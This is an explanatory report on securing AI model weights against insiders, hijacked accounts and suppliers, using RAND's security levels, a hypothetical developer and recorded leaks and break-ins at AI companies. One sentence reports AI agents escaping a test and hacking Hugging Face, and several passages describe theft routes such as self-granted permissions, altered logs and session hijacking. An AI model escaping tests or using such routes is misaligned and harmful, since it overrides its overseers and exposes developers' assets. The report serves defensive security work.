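# Protecting AI model weights from insiders and hijacked accounts: access control, copy limits and confidential computing

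## What model weights are and who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that store everything an AI model learns during training. A large language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access through an online service, where they can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without those controls.

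Much of protecting weights is ordinary computer security, which keeps strangers off a company's network. It does little against people who already have access: an engineer who works with the weights, an administrator at the cloud company that hosts them, or an outsider who has taken over either one's account.

### The file and its size

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns, including biases, which a layer adds to its result rather than multiplying by them. Running the model also requires its architecture, which specifies the number and size of its layers and how they connect.

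The size of the file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. A parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, one byte in an 8-bit format, and half a byte in a 4-bit format. The calculations from here on use made-up figures for a fictional developer. Its best model has 2 trillion parameters at one byte each, so the file is 2 terabytes. The same model would take 4 terabytes at 16 bits and 1 terabyte at 4 bits. These sizes are realistic, since RAND already described frontier models, the most capable of their day, as terabytes in size in 2024.

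A large file is harder to move unnoticed than a small one, but a thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, so an attacker could reduce the precision of every weight and take a copy half the size of the invented developer's file. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, and RAND thinks it possible that a quarter of such a model's weights would be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression can also shrink a copy. RAND advises planning for an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one, which for the invented developer means 200 gigabytes or less.

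### Where the copies are

A model in use exists in many places at once. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and the premises of any other organisation that runs its own copy of the model.

During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights to disk, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase the work so far. A late checkpoint is nearly the same as the finished model and deserves the same protection. Researchers then load the model onto their own clusters to fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), test it or study its inner workings. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights.

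Serving a model to the public requires copies of its weights on many machines. Each machine reads the weight file from storage and loads it into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, rates serving as a high-risk phase because it spreads across rented accelerators and shared data centres in many locations, and because the same file stays in place, unchanged, through millions of requests.

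Other organisations hold some copies with the developer's consent. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does national security research for the US government, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The developer then depends on the other organisation's administrators. Some copies are also kept in certain places for convenience. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group on protecting frontier models, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected developers to scale back.

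The invented developer keeps 12 stored copies of its model: one on the training cluster, two in central storage, three on research clusters, five at the data centres that serve customers, and one with a cloud partner. This count excludes the working copies in accelerator memory, which come and go as machines start and stop. A thief needs only one copy, so the model is only as secure as its least protected copy. RAND likewise says that extra copies leave the weights open to theft even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

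### What a thief gains and still needs

Producing the weights accounts for nearly all the expense of a model. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To reproduce one, a rival would need the training data, the algorithmic improvements and a great deal of computing, which RAND estimates at thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A thief who has the weights needs none of this and, according to RAND, has only two requirements left to meet.

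One is hardware to run the model. Assuming a round 200 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, ten accelerators can just hold the invented developer's 2 terabytes, and a working system needs some more for the data it processes. A 4-bit copy would fit on about half as many. A hobbyist with a single machine couldn't run either version, but the hardware is a small expense for a company or a state. In 2024, RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

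To use the weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many employees must know. RAND adds that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Defenders should therefore not rely on the secrecy of the architecture to make stolen weights useless.

Theft also removes safeguards. The online service's filters and monitoring don't apply to stolen weights, and thieves have no reputation or customers to lose. Other safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip these out and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the result to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights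 for anyone to download, but potentially without any of the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model weights. It can close a customer's account at once, but it cannot delete a file from someone else's disk, and whoever holds the copy can easily make more. Changing passwords and encryption keys protects only the copies the developer still holds. The developer may not even notice the theft, because an intruder can copy the weights without altering the original, as SecurityWeek observed in 2024. Much of the defence therefore has to work before or during the copying.

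Besides model weights, an AI company's secrets include the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), examines this know-how. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas know-how is scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. Measures that rely on the large size of the weights file, such as limits on outgoing data, therefore give little protection to an idea that fits in a few lines. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are one model, which will age. A stolen training method is useful only once someone with enough computing power, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model they build. Weights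 can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### Insiders and privileged accounts

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it or is forced to. Insiders include employees, contractors, and the staff of suppliers and cloud providers. OpenAI's 2025 statement on its approach to security lists insider threats and the supply chain among the risks the company invests in countering. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else.

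Employees can also let attackers in through carelessness. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, the attacker is the outsider who then signs in with it. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes of this kind.

A dishonest insider and such an outsider both work through an account. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *privileged account* as a system account with the authorisations of a privileged user. Its entry *superuser* defines that user as someone authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Privileged user accounts* also includes users with limited privileges who can nevertheless bypass some of a system's controls. The broader definition suits weights better, so here a privileged account is any account, human or machine, whose permissions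 extend to the weights, their keys or the systems that protect them. The program that loads the model onto serving machines has such an account, as does an administrator who has no permission to read the weights file but can grant it.

At the hypothetical developer, 200 people have read access to the weights. If each of them can read all 12 stored copies, the security team must account for 2,400 pairings of person and copy. It must also consider machine accounts and the administrators who could give more people read access.

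Defenders treat dishonest employees and hijacked accounts together because requests from the two look alike. In both cases, a request for the weights comes from a valid account, perhaps from the right laptop at a normal hour, and nothing in it shows whether the engineer or an intruder typed it. Limiting what the account can do works against both, so RAND expects measures against insiders to also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices.

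Developers need some different defences against insiders and hijacked accounts. A stronger login keeps out someone with a stolen password but doesn't stop the engineer it belongs to. A background check may reveal a problem with the engineer, but it doesn't help against a stranger using the engineer's credentials. Insiders also know the systems and can walk into the building, while an outside group may have more skill and money. Developers can get the most from defences that restrict what an account can do, because these apply whoever is using it.

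### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Security engineers apply it to data in three states.

Standard encryption technology protects the weights file both on disk and in transit between machines, so someone who steals the disk or taps the line can't read it. For storage, RAND's benchmark for a reasonably careful company includes 256-bit encryption, with the keys held in a key management system, a dedicated service that keeps them out of ordinary files.

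Neither does much to protect against a privileged account. The storage system decrypts the file for every account that has permission to read it, because legitimate work would otherwise stop. For the 200 readers at the invented developer, the encrypted disk is effectively no different from an unencrypted one. Encryption in storage still helps, because an attacker needs the key as well as the disk, and a company can guard a short key more closely than 2 terabytes of data. But the protection is then only as good as the rules about who can obtain the key.

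Ordinary encryption does not protect weights in the third state, data in use. To produce a token, an accelerator must multiply its input by the actual weights, because multiplying by encrypted weights would give meaningless output. The serving machine therefore obtains the key, decrypts the file and keeps the plain weights in memory for as long as the service runs. An administrator with full control of that machine may be able to read them there, however strong the disk encryption is. Confidential computing, which runs the model inside hardware that hides its memory even from the machine's administrators, is the main attempt to prevent this.

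### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each tied to a class of attacker. The sizes in the right-hand column come from RAND's definitions of those classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | What the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
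| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
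| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company can meet every SL2 requirement without any specific defense against a dishonest engineer. The insider at SL3 is someone like a disgruntled member of the research team. RAND's definitions place an employee recruited and equipped by a foreign intelligence service at SL4 or SL5, along with the service itself.

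The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND found that the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the levels above it. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind.

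The invented developer is at SL2. It keeps its weights only on servers, in encrypted storage, and logs every access. It fails SL3 mainly because 200 people can read the weights directly. At that level, RAND allows no one direct read access to any copy, not even authorised staff, because anyone who can read the file can easily copy it.

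## Recorded thefts, leaks and break-ins at AI companies

As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. People have leaked the weights of two less closely held models, an engineer has stolen documents, and intruders have reached internal messages, source code and, in one case, a restricted model that they could use but not copy. Most of these incidents began with access that a company had granted. The evidence is uneven. A jury has convicted one engineer and prosecutors have charged another, but much of the rest comes from statements by the companies or the intruders.

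### Two models whose weights leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them under a non-commercial licence. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights, a download in which recipients can share pieces of the file with each other. Nobody has publicly established who supplied the files, but it may have been an approved researcher or someone who got a copy from one. The leaker did not need to break into Meta's network, because Meta was sending the weights to applicants.

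Meta sent takedown notices against some copies but kept sharing the models with researchers, and in July 2023 it released their successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The four leaked models total about 118 billion parameters, or roughly 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is slightly more than the 200 gigabytes the hypothetical developer should plan for after compression, and people shared the files over home internet connections.

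The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly". The leaked copy had reduced numerical precision and contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy. Mensch did not name the employee or the customer. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand that the files be removed.

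Both developers had chosen to give copies to people outside the company, so neither leak is much evidence of how hard it is to steal weights that a developer keeps to itself. The leaks are more relevant to copies held by partners. The invented developer's twelfth copy is with a cloud partner, and the developer's controls on its own 200 readers don't cover that partner's staff.

### Employees: one conviction and one pending charge

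Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential files about them. An indictment accused him of uploading more than 500 of these files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. Prosecutors said a Chinese technology company recruited him as its chief technology officer less than a month after the first upload. He later founded his own AI company.

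Prosecutors also said Ding avoided notice by copying material into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The uploaded files were therefore new documents rather than copies of the originals. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as though he was at work.

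Google noticed in December 2023, seven months after the last upload in that period, when Ding moved more files to a personal account while in China. He told the company's investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he resigned soon after. Google then learned that he had pitched his company to investors at a conference in China. The FBI searched his house and his cloud account, and arrested him in March 2024.

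In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of taking thousands of confidential pages about Google's AI work for China's benefit, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. The verdict establishes that he stole the material, but not necessarily every detail that prosecutors alleged in 2024. The files contained know-how about the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, not the model weights. This is the best-documented insider theft from an AI company.

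Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, and the case has not reached a verdict. According to the Department of Justice press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September, hidden in toilet paper behind the television in a meeting room for executives and connected to the set's USB port. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what, if anything, it recorded.

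Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or join meetings there. Prosecutors allege that he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They also allege that he left a bag in another room that day, and that security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder inside (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI told the FBI about the discovery and dismissed him.

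In a later court filing, prosecutors said that Alfozan had used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, including which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. They also said that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors allege that his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official. If the allegations are true, an engineer with ordinary access tried to get information that his account could not give him, and used a company tool to prepare. The charge concerns conversations and does not involve model weights.

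In a third insider dispute, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued a former engineer in federal court in California in August 2025. xAI alleged that the engineer had copied confidential files to a personal device before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

### Break-ins through accounts and suppliers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not breach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not disclose the break-in publicly. It became public in July 2024, when two people described it anonymously to *The New York Times*, according to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024). Executives believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and decided not to notify law enforcement, according to *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*,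 Slashdot's summary of the newspaper's report.

Reuters later reported that the hacker took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If that is right, the break-in was limited, but any employee's account would have exposed the same details. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in.

Three of the break-ins reported in 2026 were by people who said they meant no harm. In the earliest, members of a private Discord channel began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it considered the model highly capable at cyberattacks. One member of the channel was a contractor with credentials for testing Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's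 restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The group used these credentials and details from a data leak at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup, to guess where the model was online.

A source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, and that it had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond an outside supplier's environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group could send requests to the model, as a paying customer does, but nothing suggests that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end this access by closing an account.

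In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, went from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the company's main code repository in less than 72 hours. The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers found the bug on 23 July and used Anthropic's Claude models to help exploit it. Two days later they controlled the forum's server, which held users' sign-in tokens, which services accept as proof that someone has already logged in. Because of a separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT.

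Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). The researchers used that connection to propose one harmless change to a documentation file, which proved they had access, then stopped and reported it. About 14 hours later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem. The attack didn't require the employee to click on anything, and a stronger password wouldn't have prevented it, because a token represents a login that has already happened.

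Hacktron said it had stopped short of reading source code. OpenAI said its review had found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint published as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. OpenAI's description is slightly broader, because a code change shows at least some code. People familiar with the company's systems told the newspaper that the repository holds the techniques that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but is not thought to hold the weights.

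In the autumn, Cathedral Systems, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting unit, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic directly, without success. It then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in ordinary business software from other suppliers, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a *Washington Post* report.

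Cathedral reported its findings in early October 2026 through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and, within them, contact details for some customers and partners. It said they had not reached customers' messages, source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before the report arrived, and that it had cut off access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers fixed the flaws, and there was no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

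The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it gains from a dramatic result. But Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the finding and also called it serious, saying it exposed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers. In a November post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would test OpenAI's defences.

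In 2026, malware that attackers had planted in an open-source software package also reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*. OpenAI was rolling out settings that would have blocked the package, but the two devices did not yet have them. One of the settings makes a computer refuse packages published too recently for others to have checked them. Even a short gap in a rollout matters because an attacker who gets malware onto an employee's machine may be able to use whatever that employee's accounts can reach.

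### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees began raising concerns about this kind of trouble before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and took them to top executives and the board, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express.

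They complained mainly that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, the one that Hacktron later reached, and anybody with access to the code could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that amount of material. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated test systems) in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked to see whether they had introduced vulnerabilities.

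Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after the Slack break-in.

OpenAI disputes parts of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository does not contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, after the Hacktron break-in and an incident in which its own AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

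The critics are anonymous and the company has a reputation to defend, so neither account can be fully trusted. They mostly agree on the central point, though. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, but Hacktron's use of one employee's account shows how much a single account could still access in July 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April, gave a commercial explanation, saying competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

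### Why the public record is incomplete

Most of these incidents came to light because someone chose to reveal them. The people who leaked the LLaMA and Mistral weights published them. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own break-ins, and a source told Bloomberg about the Mythos group. When the person involved tried to hide, detection times varied. OpenAI staff found the recorder within about two days, but Google took about 19 months from Ding's first upload to notice him. An intelligence service that had copied a frontier model would have good reason to use it secretly.

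Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year, until anonymous sources described it. OpenAI and Anthropic say that intruders did not reach their weights. They have the best view of their own logs, but they also have a strong reason to reassure customers and investors. The break-ins by researchers provide only limited evidence of how well the weights are protected. Hacktron stopped once it could see that the repository was sensitive, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it could have used the same account to get closer to the weights.

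The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that no one has stolen a closed frontier model's weights, but much stronger evidence that no one has published them. Users would probably recognise a published model within days, as they did with Mistral's.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or just below RAND's SL3, a level that protects against insiders but not leading states. Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, told the newspaper that neither company fully met SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

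The newspaper's report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work, and strictly limited the use of its development computers.

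## The routes by which an insider or a hijacked account could take the weights

Known incidents cover only some of the ways that weights could leave a company. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a method that brings a thief closer to the weights, such as stealing a password, bribing an employee or breaking into a building. About a dozen directly concern insiders and accounts.

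### How RAND built and scored its list

RAND's researchers collected methods from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They kept a method if they found a real case in which it had worked, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely. They also kept a few methods because several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the framework to AI companies' know-how and listed 44 vectors, again in nine categories.

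Each method has five scores, one for each class of attacker used to define SL1 to SL5. A score of 1 means at most a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND calls the result a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND discarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

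Each score assumes a single attempt by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security. RAND counts the attempt as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when other steps remain. A score of 4 for bribery therefore does not mean that a criminal gang has a 60 to 80% chance of getting the weights. The invented developer is at SL2, so it should be somewhat harder to attack than the company assumed in the scores.

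Attackers can try more than once. A method that works 20% of the time has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of working at least once in five independent attempts. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 covers.

### The scores for people and accounts

These are RAND's 2024 scores for the methods most relevant here. Social engineering means deceiving people into doing something that helps an attack. Privilege escalation means using existing access to a system to gain more permissions.

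| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribery and willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
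| Less secure extra copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternative login paths | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Third-party services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Third-party code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Taking over an account is much easier than recruiting its owner. RAND gives an amateur with $1,000 and a few days a 40 to 60% chance of some success through social engineering. Bribery and extortion are out of reach for most small attackers, but RAND scores them 4 for a crime syndicate. Planted job candidates are a concern only when the attacker is a state. RAND assigns each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1, so a company needs to defend against planted candidates at SL4 but not at SL3.

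The experts largely agreed about attacks on accounts but disagreed widely about human recruitment and suppliers, so the scores in the bribery and vendor rows are less certain than those in the password rows. The score of 1 for extortion by lone professionals looks low, since RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to attempt the attack, which may partly explain the low score.

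The table has no row for an employee who decides alone to steal the weights, because RAND treats that person as a type of attacker who could use many of the methods.

### Recruited, deceived and careless insiders

A spy can get an employee's help by posing as someone else and giving a false reason for the request. RAND thinks that people without experience of espionage often miss this and picture a recruiter who openly asks for a betrayal, which many employees would refuse and might report. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive may believe they are helping a campaign for openness, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast may believe they are slowing it down. The employee may not recognise a bribe that looks like payment for trying out a new product.

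Loyalty to the employer therefore protects less than it seems to, and warning staff about foreign agents covers only some of the approaches they might receive. Money is not always the motive, either. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for it for well over a decade.

RAND describes a form of extortion in which recruiters talk an insider into a small breach that seems harmless, then threaten to report it unless the insider keeps cooperating. States can also plant their own agents in a company. Because many employers look for similar qualifications, a state can train its agents first and choose the target company later.

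Careless employees are also an insider risk. US government definitions of the term cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). In a 2021 survey that RAND cites, 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62% shared them by text message or email. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, 19 times the size of the invented developer's weights file, because an access token (a digital pass to stored files) covered more than its creator intended.

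### A researcher with read permission

The most direct route starts with one of the 200 researchers at the invented developer who can read the weights. The researcher opens the file, copies it to a machine they control, and moves the copy out over the network or on a storage device. They don't need to break into anything, and opening the file looks like ordinary work. The route is the same whether the researcher is greedy, frightened or deceived.

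In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the director of the RAND centre that produced the 2024 study, argued that no head of a frontier lab has 50 employees they could be even 98% sure would not steal the weights. With 50 such people, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For the invented developer's 200 readers, it is below 2%.

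This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Being 98% sure that someone is trustworthy doesn't mean that 2 in 100 such people steal. If they did, companies with hundreds of readers would routinely lose their weights. But the number of readers matters even at much lower theft rates. If each reader independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the file, the invented developer would face an 18% chance of at least one theft. With ten readers, the chance would be about 1%.

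The developer can block this route at the start by removing the read permission. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not need full read access, so researchers could use the model through a hardened interface that does not give them the file. If a researcher has already made a copy, a cap on outgoing data can still stop it from leaving. Vetting and monitoring may catch the person earlier, but they depend on someone noticing a motive or a change in behaviour.

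Extra copies offer a way around these controls. RAND warns of backups, local research copies and leftover training checkpoints that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected properly. The invented developer knows of 12 copies. If a researcher made a thirteenth for an experiment and forgot to delete it, the restrictions on the other 12 would not protect it.

### An administrator of the machines or the cloud

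An administrator without permission to read the weights may still be able to get them. They might grant that permission to themselves or to another account they control. They might restore a backup to a machine where the usual restrictions don't apply, or read the weights from the memory of a machine running the model. They may also be able to change the logs that would show any of this.

Emergency access makes the problem worse. Experts told RAND that even well-defended companies may give certain people "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key. These people may work in operations, the legal department or law enforcement. RAND is particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many other defences, and because some of those who hold it know little about technology and are easier to attack.

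Removing read permissions from the 200 researchers doesn't affect this route. The developer has to block it by requiring a second person to approve the administrator's permission changes. It can also give control of the keys to people who don't run the machines, keep the logs where the administrator can't alter them, and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses emergency access.

Cloud administrators are harder to guard against because they work for another company. The developer can't vet them or make them ask for approval, except through a contract with their employer. Confidential computing is the main technical defense against them.

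### A hijacked employee session

An outsider can take over an account by stealing a password or a sign-in token. Many companies require a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, but RAND warns that slightly more advanced social engineering can get past the most common kinds. RAND recommends physical security keys, which resist fake login pages much better.

At the invented developer, an attacker needs only one of the 200 people who can read the weights to make a mistake. If each had a 1% chance of falling for a well-made fake login page, the attacker would have an 87% chance of catching at least one. The attacker could then do whatever that researcher can do. If the stolen account can't read the weights, the attacker must move from it to an account with more access. RAND estimates that crime syndicates and more capable attackers have a better than 80% chance of escalating privileges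 at a company with basic security.

This extra step gives defenders more chances to stop an intruder. They can block a stolen password from working on an unknown device and make login tokens expire quickly. They can also limit what each account can reach, so that an ordinary employee's account provides no path to the weights. An intruder also has to explore the network to find things, which may look unusual compared with a researcher's daily work.

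Attackers can use alternative login paths to get around a well-protected main login. For example, a company may neglect the process for a lost security key, or leave an old login service running for compatibility. RAND scores these paths lower than social engineering because finding them takes patient searching, but thinks exploiting one should be fairly easy once it is found. Every way of getting into an account therefore needs protection as strong as the main login's.

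### A supplier or an automated build account

A build account is a machine account that automatically assembles code into a finished program and installs it on servers. At the invented developer, the program that serves the model must be able to read the weights, so anyone who can change that program can use its permission to read them. An attacker who can control the build account or alter some of the code it uses may therefore not need a researcher's account.

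Suppliers provide much of that code. In an attack that began in 2019, a group that Nevo links to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, according to Rodriguez and Harris' interview, and the attackers used it to plant more malware in over 200 of them. The attackers went undetected for about 14 months.

Suppliers may also hold passwords or data. RAND scores vendors with access to information lower than third-party code (2 versus 4 for a crime syndicate). In April, outsiders used a contractor's credentials to access Claude Mythos Preview. They reached only the running model, not its weights, but the incident shows that this path can be open to people with few resources.

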